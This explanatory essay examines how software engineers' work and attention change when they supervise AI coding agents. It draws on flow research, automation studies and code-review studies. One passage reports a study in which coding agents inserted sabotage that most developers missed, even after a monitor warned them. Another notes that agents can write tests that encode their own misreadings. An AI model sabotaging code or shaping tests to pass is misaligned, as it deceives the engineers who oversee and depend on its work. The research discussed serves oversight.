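# From writing code to supervising AI coding agents: how a software engineer's work changes and what is lost

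## How software was written before coding agents, and what an engineer does now

Software engineering is the work of specifying, building, checking and maintaining computer programs that other people depend on. It became a separate discipline after the "software crisis" of the late 1960s (Schieferdecker, 2026, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*). Writing code was always only part of the work, but for most of the discipline's history, the person who worked out a change also wrote it. Since 2025, engineers have increasingly handed the writing to coding agents. A coding agent is an AI model with tools that plans a change, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns a finished result with little step-by-step direction. The engineer instructs the agent, checks its work and decides what to ship.

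Many engineers like supervising coding agents. Others miss being absorbed in a hard problem for hours, a state psychologists call flow, or worry that they no longer understand the systems they are responsible for. Following one small piece of work helps explain both reactions.

### One change, made by hand

Suppose a company takes payments through a form on its website, and a colleague asks for a daily limit of 500 euros per customer. The change seems to need only one line of code.

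The engineer starts with the request, which leaves too much undecided to build yet. Does the day begin at midnight in the customer's time zone or the servers'? Does a refund free up some of the customer's limit? What should the form show someone who reaches the limit? The program will do something in each case even if nobody has chosen what, so she goes back to the colleague and asks.

Then she reads the existing code to find where it charges the card and where it stores past payments. She notices that the company's mobile app charges cards through the same function on the server. A check in the web form alone would leave the app with no limit, so the check has to go on the server, just before the charge. A second design problem takes longer. If a customer has already spent 450 euros and sends two payments of 40 at the same instant, each check reads a total of 450, adds 40, gets 490 and lets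 the payment through. The customer has spent 530 euros by the end of the day. To prevent this, the code has to make the second payment wait for the first.

She writes perhaps twenty lines of code. On the first run, the program refuses a payment that brings the total to exactly 500, because she typed "greater than or equal to" where she meant "greater than". She spends a while finding the mistake, which is called debugging. She also writes automated tests, which are short programs that run the code and check that it does what it should. One test checks that a payment bringing the total to exactly 500 succeeds, another checks that a payment taking it a cent over is refused, and a third sends two payments at once. The tests stay in the codebase (all of the program's code), so if someone makes a change next year that breaks the limit, a test will fail.

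So far she has worked alone. To add her change to the shared code, she opens a pull request, which lets colleagues check the change before anyone merges it. This starts continuous integration, in which a server builds the program with her change included and runs everyone's automated tests. A colleague also reads the change and comments on it. Many companies forbid merging without this code review. The colleague might ask whether an automatic subscription renewal counts towards the limit, which nobody had thought about. She fixes that, merges the change, and releases it to a small share of customers first while she watches the error reports. If it fails at the weekend, she gets called.

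Engineers have long split this sequence into two loops. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) describes the inner loop as writing, testing and debugging, and the outer loop as everything from submitting the change to watching it run. The consultancy Thoughtworks puts the boundary at the command that sends code from the engineer's own machine to the shared copy.

### The same change, delegated

With an agent, the engineer writes a description of the task instead of the code. The agent searches the codebase, edits files, runs the tests, corrects its edits when tests fail, and opens a pull request. *The Factory Model* (Osmani, 2026) describes agents that work this way for thirty minutes, several hours, and increasingly days. They install the software they need, look up solutions online, and search the change history to see who last changed a part of the system. Meanwhile, the engineer does something else,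 often starting another agent.

| Step | By hand | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | The engineer asks what "a day" means | The engineer still asks, and writes the answers into the instructions |
| Reading existing code | The engineer | The agent; the engineer reads what she needs to judge the result |
| Design | The engineer | The agent proposes; the engineer accepts or redirects |
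| Writing | The engineer | The agent |
| Debugging | The engineer | The agent, unless it gets stuck |
| Testing | The engineer writes the tests | The agent writes and runs them; the engineer judges whether they test the right thing |
| Review | A colleague | The engineer, then usually a colleague, often with an AI reviewer as well |
| Release | The engineer, who answers for it | The engineer, who still answers for it |

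The first and last rows hardly change, but in the rows between them, a delegated change can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the instructions leave out the time zone. Osmani warns that agents fill such gaps with assumptions, so this one uses the server's clock in the code and then in the tests it writes. Every test passes, but a customer in Tokyo gets a limit that resets in the middle of the morning. Osmani recommends writing the tests first, based on the request, and confirming that they fail before letting the agent write code until they pass. This keeps the tests from simply recording whatever the code does, but they still won't catch the time zone error unless somebody thought of time zones.

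Tests therefore have a second use that they lacked when engineers wrote the code by hand. Schieferdecker describes them changing from a check at the end into continuous feedback that the agent uses to decide its next step. Similarly, the written specification used to describe the system for human readers, and now it also guides the agent that builds it.

Writers disagree about how much of the review people should still do. In February 2026 Osmani called human review the safety system, and argued that reviewers need more skill than before because agents' mistakes look good enough to pass a casual reading. In late November, Paxton (2026) wrote in *What Remains of Software Engineering* that having a human look over every line "is increasingly a waste of time". Paxton would have agents do the reviewing, and have a person read their report and ask whether the change was worth making. On the payment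 form, that person would confirm that the company wants a limit and would trust the reviewing agent to catch the two simultaneous payments. Neither writer offers measurements. Models improved in the nine months between the two essays, which may explain part of the disagreement, and a team that handles payments has more reason to agree with Osmani than a team that makes games.

The researchers Vella and Blincoe call the new activity "supervisory engineering work". It consists of directing an AI, evaluating what it produces and correcting it. Vella, whom Fowler quotes, suggests that it forms a "middle loop" between the two older loops.

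All of this assumes that the engineer checks the agent's work. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) use the popular term "vibe coding" for when the user tells the agent what to do, reads none of the code and notices only what is visibly broken. They call the supervised kind "agentic engineering" and regard the two as ends of a spectrum with a blurry middle. Vibe coding can suit a weekend toy project, but not a payment form.

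### How the tools developed

The first widely used AI help with code was autocomplete. GitHub's Copilot, previewed in 2021, offered to finish the line or function an engineer had begun. It saved keystrokes, but she still wrote, ran and debugged the program herself. After ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, engineers began to describe what they wanted in ordinary language, then copy the answer into their files and try it. With both tools, the engineer had to move every result between the tool and the program herself.

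Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025, and rival products followed. These coding agents could open the files, run the program and respond to error messages themselves, so engineers no longer had to. At first, most engineers watched the agent work. Osmani treats this as a separate generation, in which the agent writes the code while the engineer follows every step and catches mistakes as they happen.

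The tools became much more reliable in late 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who has chronicled them closely, describes a "November 2025 inflection point" in the talk *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*. Willison says "the coding agents got good", meaning good enough to use for real work, and connects this with the training that OpenAI and Anthropic had done for most of 2025. They had used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Code suits that method well because running it against tests shows whether it works. By late 2026 agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

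These dates matter for reading the research because many studies from before late 2025 deal with coding assistants, the wider class of tools that includes autocomplete and chat. Accepting a suggested line every few seconds is very different work from coming back after an hour to a finished pull request.

### How far the shift has gone

Google's figures are the most quoted. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI generated 25 percent of the company's new code in 2024, 50 percent in the autumn of 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, also said the company's workflow was now "truly agentic". Snap's chief executive gave a figure of 65 percent the same month.

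Google has not defined how it measures the share of its code that AI generates, as Particle.news' *Google Says AI Now Generates 75% of Its New Code* points out. The figure might include both a line that an engineer accepted from autocomplete and a pull request that an agent wrote overnight. One company also doesn't represent the industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure with a survey by Sonar, a firm that sells code-checking tools. The survey's 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. The survey used a looser definition, covered an earlier period and relied on people's guesses about their own work. Still, it is clear enough that AI is generating more of the code, and engineers in surveys also report spending less time writing it.

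Some Google employees have been sharing memes about how badly the company's AI does the work Pichai praises it for, according to 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks*. By October 2026, Pichai was saying that the share of AI-written code had lost its relevance and that Google now tracks productivity and quality, Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*.

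Pichai had good reason to drop it, because the share of code AI writes doesn't measure the share of the work it does. If an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a week by hand while an agent adds 300 more, AI writes 75 percent of the new code, even though she types as much as before. Lines of code are also a poor measure of effort. The twenty lines for the spending limit were quick to write; the time went into finding out what "a day" meant and seeing that two payments made at the same time could both get through.

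Writing code also took up less of the job than outsiders tend to think. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review which found that developers spend between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, depending on the study, and data from some 6,000 developers at Microsoft were consistent with this. The range is so wide partly because jobs differ. But even at 61 percent, a tool that did all the coding instantly would leave well over a third of the working week unchanged. Pichai's own earlier estimates show the same gap between AI's role in coding and its effect on engineers' overall speed. In a June 2025 podcast interview, he said that about 30 percent of Google's code used AI suggestions, and that AI had made its engineers about 10 percent faster.

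### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, divide the job in a way that fits these numbers better, which they call the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning it. Executing covers design and implementation. Delivering covers testing, verification, integration, maintenance and accountability for the result. An engineer moves back and forth between these layers during a project. For the payment form, settling what counts as a day is part of deciding. Writing the twenty lines, including the trick that makes one payment wait, is part of executing. The tests, the review and the weekend phone calls are part of delivering.

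Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has compressed the middle layer and left the outer two largely as they were. Their main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's shared code. Agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code written but only 30 percent more releases, and they conclude that the pace is limited by the people who decide what to build and deliver it. That is probably part of the explanation, but there are other possible ones. Agents tend to write wordy code (Paxton complains of enormous files full of duplicated calls), so the amount of useful work may have grown less than eightfold. Some teams also release on a fixed schedule and put more into each release.

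At a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan said that execution was only ever about a third of the job (Fortune, 2026). He said the layers around it are "arguably expanding", because projects are easier to start when building software takes less work.

AI may also take over work in the outer layers. Paxton expects it to drive more and more of the design documents as well as the code. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once a team can delegate a decision to AI, that decision stops being a competitive advantage and human judgement moves up to the next one. This makes their claim about deciding hard to disprove, because any decision that agents take over is by definition no longer part of that layer. Their claim about accountability is stronger, because the barrier to handing it to AI is partly law and custom. A society can keep a person answerable for a payment system even after the technical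 reasons for doing so have gone.

They add that deciding and delivering both require a deep human understanding of the codebase, the business and the environment in which the software runs. An engineer might lose some of that understanding when an agent does the executing. When the engineer built the spending limit by hand, she picked up much of it as she worked. While looking for somewhere to put her twenty lines, she found out that the mobile app shares the charging function. When an agent does the looking, she finds out only if she reads its plan closely or looks for herself.

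## Theories of attention: why writing code can absorb a person and supervising often does not

An engineer who builds the spending limit by hand may lose track of time for a whole afternoon. If she delegates it, she will probably stay aware of the time because she checks on the agent every few minutes. Psychologists have studied the first experience since the 1970s, and researchers who studied people supervising factories and robots have described something close to the second since the 1980s. None of them were studying coding agents, so their theories give reasons to expect a change in the engineer's attention but don't show how large it is.

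### What flow requires

In *Finding Flow* (1997), the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi describes three conditions under which people tend to become absorbed in an activity, a state he calls flow. They have clear goals, so they can act without stopping to ask what to do next; they get immediate feedback; and the task takes all of their skill while remaining "just about manageable". He lists writing a computer program among the activities that suit flow, along with climbing a mountain and performing surgery.

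Much of his evidence comes from people who carried a pager that went off at random times of day. Each time, they wrote down what they were doing and rated their state of mind. His laboratory in Chicago collected about 70,000 pages of these notes from 2,300 people. They reported flow more often at work than in their free time, even though they were less happy than average while working. These ratings are more trustworthy than memories because people gave them on the spot, but they show only which activities go together with flow, not how much each condition contributes to it.

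Writing the spending limit by hand meets the conditions fairly well. The goal for the next few minutes is usually obvious, such as finding where the server charges the card or making a failing test pass. When the engineer changes "greater than or equal to" to "greater than" and reruns the test, she knows within seconds whether she was right. Handling the two simultaneous payments is about the right difficulty for a competent engineer. Plenty of programming is less absorbing. Making the same small edit in forty files offers no challenge, and a test suite that takes ten minutes to run makes the feedback too slow.

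An engineer supervising an agent still has a clear overall goal, but she loses the chain of small goals within it, because the agent works out each next step and she joins in when it finishes or needs permission.

Her own actions are now instructions and approvals, and feedback on them comes late. She finds out whether an instruction worked when the agent returns, perhaps fifteen minutes later. Feedback on an approval can take much longer. If she accepts the version that uses the server's clock, every test passes, and she first learns of the mistake when a customer in Tokyo complains.

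The difficulty also becomes uneven. Approving a command that runs the tests takes almost no skill, while judging whether an unfamiliar change handles simultaneous payments may take more knowledge of the code than the engineer has. The average difficulty of an afternoon of supervision can match her skill even when very little of the work does.

Agents don't always break flow, though. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (Starr, Mann and Storey, 2026) cites a study by Pimenova and colleagues that found joy and flow to be prominent in vibe coding. That fits Csikszentmihalyi's account, since the goals and the feedback stay close together when the user asks for something, sees it on the screen and asks for the next thing. But an engineer responsible for a payment form has to keep stopping to check what the agent gives her, which interrupts her flow.

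### Absorption and progress can come apart

Starr, Mann and Storey built their theory from interviews with professional developers, so it is closer to this subject than Csikszentmihalyi's work on skiers and choirs. They had already interviewed 27 developers for a study of troubleshooting. From these they chose 12 who had talked about flow or about keeping a piece of work going, and in 2025 asked each to walk through a recent task. In 2026 they showed diagrams of the theory to eight of the 12 and asked how well it matched their experience. By then many of the eight were working with agents.

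The theory separates three experiences. Flow is immersion, with attention settled on the task. Momentum is the sense of progress towards the task's goal. Motivation is the energy and willingness to do the task, which Starr and colleagues trace to caring about the result or the people it is for.

Absorption, enjoyment and motivation do not always occur together. Several interviewees described being completely absorbed by a bug while getting nowhere with it, and one said that anger could hold their attention as well as interest could. Csikszentmihalyi's flow is enjoyable, so these developers use the word "flow" more broadly than he does. Motivation can disappear for reasons unrelated to how absorbing the work is. One developer never wanted to touch a project again after a colleague posted a public message blaming them for an old bug.

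Engineers working with agents may more often have momentum without much flow. One interviewee wrote to the researchers that implementation used to bring on "a deep, almost meditative state". With several agents running, the interviewee wrote, this happens much less, "and yet my sense of forward motion is stronger". An engineer can therefore say without contradiction that she has lost flow and that her work is going well. A survey question about whether she feels productive would miss the loss of flow.

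Starr and colleagues also suggest why developers lose flow when they work with agents. Developers stay immersed when each step shows them the next one ("continuity of orientation" in the theory). One interviewee finds it disruptive to wait about 15 minutes for an agent and then have to work out again where things stand. Another no longer reaches flow when working with agents, and a third said that people across their team had lost it.

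A second mechanism concerns tiredness. Interviewees compared a task to a hill. On the way up, they work out what the problem is and whether their plan can succeed, and several felt anxious while doing so. On the way down, they know what to do and only have to do it. Agents shorten the way down because they write the code quickly once the plan is clear. One developer wondered whether working with agents was so tiring because the next climb began straight away. If that is right, engineers used to get some rest while typing out code they had already worked out.

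These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The researchers picked 12 people who had something to say about flow or sustaining their work, built the theory from what they said, and eight of the same people then confirmed it. The researchers did not watch them work or compare the same task with and without an agent. The authors disclose that the first author makes a tool that measures momentum and the second works for a company that sells AI-assisted software delivery. The study is mainly useful for giving later research better questions, especially by separating flow from progress.

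### Interruptions and the two kinds of schedule

Programmers complained about meetings breaking up their afternoons long before coding agents existed. In *Maker's Schedule, Manager's Schedule*, Graham (2009), a programmer who became an investor, explains the complaint by how differently managers and makers use time. Managers divide the day into hours and expect to change subject every hour, so a meeting takes up one slot. People who make things prefer to work in units of at least half a day, because an hour is "barely enough time to get started" on writing or programming. A single meeting can ruin an afternoon by splitting it into two pieces, each too short for anything hard. It can also affect the morning, because people are less likely to begin something ambitious if they expect to have to stop.

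The interviews by Starr and colleagues help explain why an hour might be too short. A developer first has to bring to mind what they call the working context, meaning the relevant parts of the system, how they fit together and what to do next. One interviewee spends about the first 20 minutes of a session on this. Another compared the working context to a castle in the head that an interruption pulls down.

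How much an interruption disrupts work depends on when it comes. Interviewees found interruptions worst while they were still trying to understand a problem, and often harmless once they knew how to proceed. The disruption also depends on how deeply they were concentrating. One developer, who rated the depth of their focus out of five, preferred 3.5 to five because at that level they could answer a colleague's message and carry on. After an interruption at five, they could almost never regain that focus, usually because they were too tired.

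Other research they cite suggests that interruptions do less harm. Brown and colleagues combined logs of developers' activity with a diary study and found that interruptions disrupt flow less once it is established. Developers in that study also experienced flow outside coding, while answering email, drafting design documents and reading documentation. None of these findings gives a reliable estimate of the minutes lost per interruption, which probably vary a great deal between fixing a typo and working on the problem of simultaneous payments.

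In Graham's terms, running agents puts an engineer on a manager's schedule with slots of a few minutes. She can't plan around the agents as she would around a meeting, because she can't predict when they will come back to her. But she can leave agents waiting more freely than she could colleagues. Graham used to see start-up founders only during office hours, which he scheduled at the end of his working day so that they never interrupted it. An engineer could likewise leave every finished change until four o'clock. Her agents would then sit idle for part of the day, and a task might be delayed by an afternoon if its agent had stopped at its first question.

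### Watching a machine that is usually right

Besides the problem of switching between agents, checking on them raises one that Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation*, about operators of automated industrial plants. Their employers had automated what they could, leaving the operators to do the rest and to notice when the automatic system went wrong. Bainbridge thought this could be one of the worst kinds of job, "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

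Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 experiments, states that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concludes that automatic alarms have to do the monitoring, but asks who will notice if the alarms fail. Requiring operators to write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

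Writers on software have returned to the paper. *AI and the ironies of automation*, for example, applies it to office work that AI agents do under human supervision. The comparison fits some parts of an engineer's day better than others. An engineer approving her fortieth harmless command in a row is much like Mackworth's subjects, because she is watching a dull series for a rare dangerous command. She is in a better position when she reads a finished pull request, because she can search for faults at her own pace and take breaks.

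Watching an agent write code live poses a different problem, because the code can appear faster than a person can read it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that agents produce 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. Bainbridge made the related point that when computers decide faster than people can follow, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

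Long and colleagues also describe a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94 percent failed to notice sabotage that the agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56 percent accepted malicious code. The most common cause the study identified was that people had barely reviewed the code. This fits exhausted attention less well than it fits another of Bainbridge's observations, that operators stop monitoring effectively once a system has worked acceptably for a long time. More breaks won't help engineers who skip review because they think it is unnecessary.

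Bainbridge also describes what people lose when they don't control a process from minute to minute. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel when an alarm sounds, and must act on very little information. Software engineers have more time than plant operators before a release, because a pull request can sit unmerged for a day while somebody thinks about it. After release, this difference shrinks. If the spending limit starts refusing every payment on a Saturday night, the engineer on call has to learn how the code works while customers are failing to pay.

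### How many agents one person can serve

An engineer who finds waiting dull can start another agent, and people do. Among the 14 experienced users whom Long and colleagues interviewed, three sessions at once was the most common arrangement. Research on robots offers a way to work out where this stops. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can manage. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it working well again:

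fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one works alone. Adding 1 counts that first robot.

Suppose a coding agent runs for 12 minutes, and then an engineer needs 4 minutes to read what it did and tell it what to do next. While it runs, she can attend to three others like it, so she can supervise four agents, returning to each every 16 minutes. She is always busy but never spends more than 4 minutes on one agent at a time.

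Crandall and colleagues note that a person returning to a robot needs some time to catch up. If the engineer takes 2 minutes to remember what an agent was doing, each visit lasts 6 minutes and the number of agents she can supervise falls to three. She also spends a third of her working day catching up.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, catching up on its situation, working out what it should do and giving the command. They found that giving the command took up a minor part of the time. They also expected interaction time to grow as people took on more robots, because there are more to keep track of and their situations differ more. The 2 minutes may therefore become 3 once the engineer has a fourth agent.

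Their own formula divides the time a robot spends making progress by the interaction time and adds nothing to the result. For a coding agent that is idle during each interaction, this gives 12 ÷ 4, or three. The two results are compatible, because an engineer who serves four such agents has three working at any moment while she attends to the fourth.

Both numbers are optimistic. Crandall and colleagues present theirs as an upper bound and derive it for identical robots that work independently, whereas two agents in one codebase may well edit the same file. In simulations, Olsen and Wood found that people left robots alone for less time than the robots could manage, either because they expected a problem or because they didn't trust the robots. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common models and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can supervise. Its explanation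 is that the real number depends on how long people think a robot can work alone, as well as on how long it actually can. If the engineer checks on an agent after 6 minutes when it could have run for 12, she can supervise only two agents.

### Whether longer runs would bring concentration back

Agents now work alone for much longer than 12 minutes; Osmani writes of hours and days. An engineer who visits each agent less often can presumably concentrate again. If runs last 120 minutes and visits last 30, the formula gives five agents, and she works in half-hour blocks instead of 4-minute ones.

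But the blocks are longer because the visits are longer. If the agents ran for 120 minutes and still needed only 4 minutes each, she could serve 31 of them and would again be changing subject every 4 minutes. Someone who takes on as many agents as possible never gets a block longer than one visit, however long the agents run.

| Agent runs alone for | Each visit takes | Agents she can serve | Longest block if she serves them all | Longest gap if she runs only one |
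|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 6 minutes, including 2 of reorientation | 3 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 4 minutes | 31 | 4 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 3 | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |

Half an hour is also too short to count as a unit of work by Graham's standard. Bainbridge's operators needed up to that long to get a feel for the plant, and the developer who takes 20 minutes to get into a task would have ten minutes left.

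The last column of the table is more encouraging. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines a person's free time as the share of the total during which a robot doesn't need them. For a single agent with 12-minute runs and 4-minute visits, that share is 75 percent. With 120-minute runs and 30-minute visits, it rises only to 80 percent, but the free time comes in pieces of two hours instead of 12 minutes, which is long enough to work on something difficult. An engineer with two such agents could visit one straight after the other and still have 90 minutes to herself. Longer runs therefore make concentration possible for an engineer who is willing to run fewer agents than she could.

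An engineer may not be willing to run fewer agents. In *The Flow Is Gone*, Danjou, who works at the software company Mergify, describes having seven terminals open, each with an agent waiting for an answer or an instruction. Danjou had predicted that flow would come back "at a different altitude", but withdrew the prediction after another month of this work. Danjou could have run one agent and gone deep, but the extra output was too valuable to give up, and competitors weren't spending three hours on problems that an agent could solve in ten minutes. Danjou expects most of the interruptions to disappear within a year as agents need fewer permissions, and thinks this will bring a smoother rhythm but not flow. This is one person's experience, but it shows a pressure to keep agents busy that the arithmetic of supervising them leaves out. A robot neglected for too long stops doing its job, whereas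 an idle coding agent has already finished its task. The idle agent still looks like waste, and an engineer whose manager counts merged changes will feel that she ought to give it more work.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that how long a robot can run unattended is a poor goal in itself. A slower robot can be left alone for longer without being more useful. A robot that takes its orders as detailed logical statements might also run for a long time, but writing the orders could take up all the time the person gained. Coding agents have the same trade-off, since a careful specification takes time to write but means the agent needs less help later. Olsen and Goodrich treat the time spent on instructions as something to reduce, but an engineer who misses concentrating might value it. An hour spent working out what counts as a day, and what should happen when two payments arrive together, could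 be the most absorbing hour she has left, though it would mean supervising three agents instead of five.

An engineer can't tell from flow theory whether she will find supervising agents absorbing. Csikszentmihalyi holds that almost any activity can produce flow under the right conditions, and he lists a supermarket clerk's job among those that people can make absorbing. Writing a specification for an agent has a clear goal and can be as hard as the engineer likes, but she gets little feedback until the agent tries to follow it.

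The theories make some predictions that evidence could contradict. Engineers who check briefly on many agents should report less flow than those who write code by hand, but may report as much progress or more. Those who run one long task and work on a problem of their own while it runs should keep more of their flow, and so should vibe coders, who don't stop to check. The theories can't establish how many engineers work in each of these ways. They also can't establish whether software gets worse when the people responsible for it are less absorbed, since an engineer can concentrate hard on a review and find the fault without enjoying the work.

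## The comparison with managing engineers, and the safeguards that management relies on

An engineer who spends her day checking in briefly on several agents works much as engineering managers already do. A manager with eight engineers can't read everything they write, and this isn't considered negligent. The manager tells the team what to build and trusts checks to catch most of the mistakes. Several writers therefore think that supervising agents is ordinary management. If they are right, engineers can borrow habits that already work for managers, and many people have already been through the same loss of flow.

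### The case for the comparison

Eini, in *15+ years of working with coding agents*, describes making this change twice. He was the main developer of RavenDB, a database, until the team grew to between five and ten full-time developers and he could no longer keep track of every line. He could often see how he would solve a problem, but he had to give it to someone who would solve it differently and who estimated several days for what felt like two hours' work. For a long time the project seemed to have stalled. Then, within a month or two, one team after another finished, and RavenDB had a lot of new features. Eini thinks he could have built two or three of them alone in that time.

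He now works with Claude in a similar way, writing the high-level design and reviewing what it produces. He compares it to a junior developer who has read everything but still misses context or misunderstands what he wants.

Osmani gives the most practical version of the argument in *Your AI coding agents need a manager* (2026). An agent needs the kind of brief a good manager writes, covering the outcome, the constraints, what not to build, which files to leave alone and how to check the result. An engineer can fully delegate mechanical work if the specification is clear, but she should set checkpoints for anything that touches a shared interface and make decisions about architecture and security herself. The spending limit therefore needs a checkpoint, because the web form and the mobile app share the function that charges the card. Osmani also recommends capping the number of agents running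 at once, so that they don't finish work faster than the engineer can review it.

*ICs Using AI Agents Should Think Like Managers* argues that people fail too, in response to the common conclusion that agents can't be managed because they fail. ("ICs" are individual contributors, engineers who manage nobody.) Its author, a manager, regularly sees developers misunderstand requirements, lose sight of the larger aim, or deliver something that works but doesn't solve the problem. Managers expect these failures, check for them, and remain accountable for what the team produces.

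That is a fair answer to anyone who expects perfect code, but it doesn't show that a manager's habits will catch an agent's mistakes. A manager could leave a line unread knowing that its author had understood it, at least when she wrote it, and that a reviewer usually had as well. If an engineer with eight agents leaves a line unread, perhaps no person has read it.

An engineer supervising agents has an advantage over a manager because she can review the work sooner. Eini used to see a developer's code days after discussing the feature, whereas an agent finishes in the time it takes him to get coffee. He still remembers the design and notices early if the work is departing from it. This advantage shrinks as engineers give agents tasks that last for hours or days.

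### What managers rely on instead of reading the code

Suppose the engineer builds the spending limit by hand and her manager never looks at the code. The manager relies on several safeguards, most of which depend on assumptions about the engineer.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it takes for granted about the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory peer review | A colleague reads the change before it joins the shared code | She understands the change, can explain it, and writes no faster than colleagues can read |
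| Automated tests | Programs check this change, and every later one, against stated expectations | She has thought about what the code should do, apart from what it happens to do |
| Gradual release | A small share of customers gets the change first | Almost nothing, provided somebody watches for trouble |
| Incident review | After a failure, the people involved work out how it happened and change something | She remembers what she was thinking, says so frankly and will remember the lesson |
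| Honest progress reports | The manager hears about a problem while there is still time to help | She knows when she is stuck and admits it |
| Reputation | Her past work tells the manager how closely to check the next piece | She will still be around next year and cares whether people trust her |
| Growth over time | Corrections now mean fewer corrections later | She learns from them |

Engineers don't always live up to this. Some report that a feature is "nearly done" for weeks, and some write tests that only confirm what their code already does. But the safeguards support one another. The manager can believe a progress report partly because a colleague will soon see the code, and because an engineer who conceals a problem damages her reputation if the problem is discovered. A safeguard may therefore work less well with agents, even if nobody has changed it, because another safeguard it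 depended on is gone.

### What code review does besides finding mistakes

Peer review is the closest substitute for the manager reading the code, and most people who do it would say its purpose is to find mistakes. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared that expectation with what happened at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 people reviewing code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions by subject.

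Finding defects was the top reason for review among 44 percent of both the programmers and the managers. Yet only 14 percent of the review comments were about defects, while 29 percent suggested improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused parts. Of the 78 comments about defects, most concerned small logic errors, six dealt with high-level problems and five with security. On this evidence, a reviewer would be more likely to spot "greater than or equal to" in the spending limit than to realise that two simultaneous payments could both get through.

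These figures count comments, and one comment that prevents overspending may matter as much as fifty about variable names. The share of defects that the reviewers caught is also unknown, because nobody knew how many defects there were.

The interviews suggest why reviewers seldom raised deep problems. Their main difficulty was understanding the change, and programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Ninety-one percent said they took longer to review files they didn't know, and 82 percent said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed. When the written description wasn't enough, reviewers often went to talk to the author in person.

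Review also helped teams in ways other than finding defects. Some authors copied in the whole team so that everyone would know about a change before it happened. One manager used reviews to prepare "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. A developer with more than 30 years in the industry said that routine review made people less protective of their code.

Google required code review from early in its history. The early employee who introduced it said the aim was to make developers write code that others could understand, and had little to do with catching bugs (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018, *Modern Code Review*). Review would also ensure that more than one person knew each part of the code. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs likewise give readable and maintainable code as the main goal in *Critique*, a chapter about Google's reviewing software.

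For the 2018 study, researchers analysed records of 9 million changes, interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44 engineers about a change that a colleague had just reviewed. All 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable, but only two said that the comments on that change had found a bug. These engineers may like review more than those who ignored the survey, but they probably value it for more than finding bugs.

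Google kept review manageable by keeping changes small. The median change modified 24 lines, one reviewer was usually enough, and half of all reviews finished within four hours. Each week, a typical developer wrote about three changes and spent 2.6 hours reviewing four others. Earlier studies that Sadowski and colleagues cite found that reviewers make fewer useful comments as changes get larger.

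The records also fit the idea that review teaches people. Developers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as those who had been there longer. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the codebase reduces the need for questions. Reviewers may also hesitate to criticise senior colleagues, which would produce the same decline even if no one had learned anything.

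### Which safeguards survive when an agent writes the code

**Gradual release carries over almost unchanged**, because it works the same way whoever wrote the code. Suppose 100,000 customers pay every day and the company first gives the new limit to 1 percent of them. If the change blocks every payment, it affects 1,000 customers instead of 100,000, and somebody notices within minutes. But if a fault affects one customer in 10,000, the chance that anyone in the first group encounters it is only about 10 percent. A limit that resets in the middle of the Tokyo morning might affect more people and still go unnoticed, because it produces no error message. Gradual release limits the harm from obvious failures, but agents' mistakes tend to look plausible, so it may miss them.

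**Existing automated tests also still work when an agent writes the code**, as long as the agent can't edit them. A test that an engineer wrote last year to check that a refund never exceeds the original payment will catch an agent's mistake as reliably as a person's. New tests are weaker protection when the agent writes them, because it can build its own misreading of the request into them, as the time zone error showed. An engineer working by hand can do the same, but she has usually had to think about the request long enough to notice some of its gaps.

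**Incident reviews change their form.** An agent can leave a log of every command and edit, which is a better record than an engineer's memory. The log is less useful for explaining why nobody questioned the design, and the agent won't remember the lesson. Osmani suggests that engineers finish each round of work by updating their checklists and AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents. A rule such as "Always use the customer's time zone" is easy to add, but it is harder to write down the general wariness about payment code that an engineer acquires from a bad incident.

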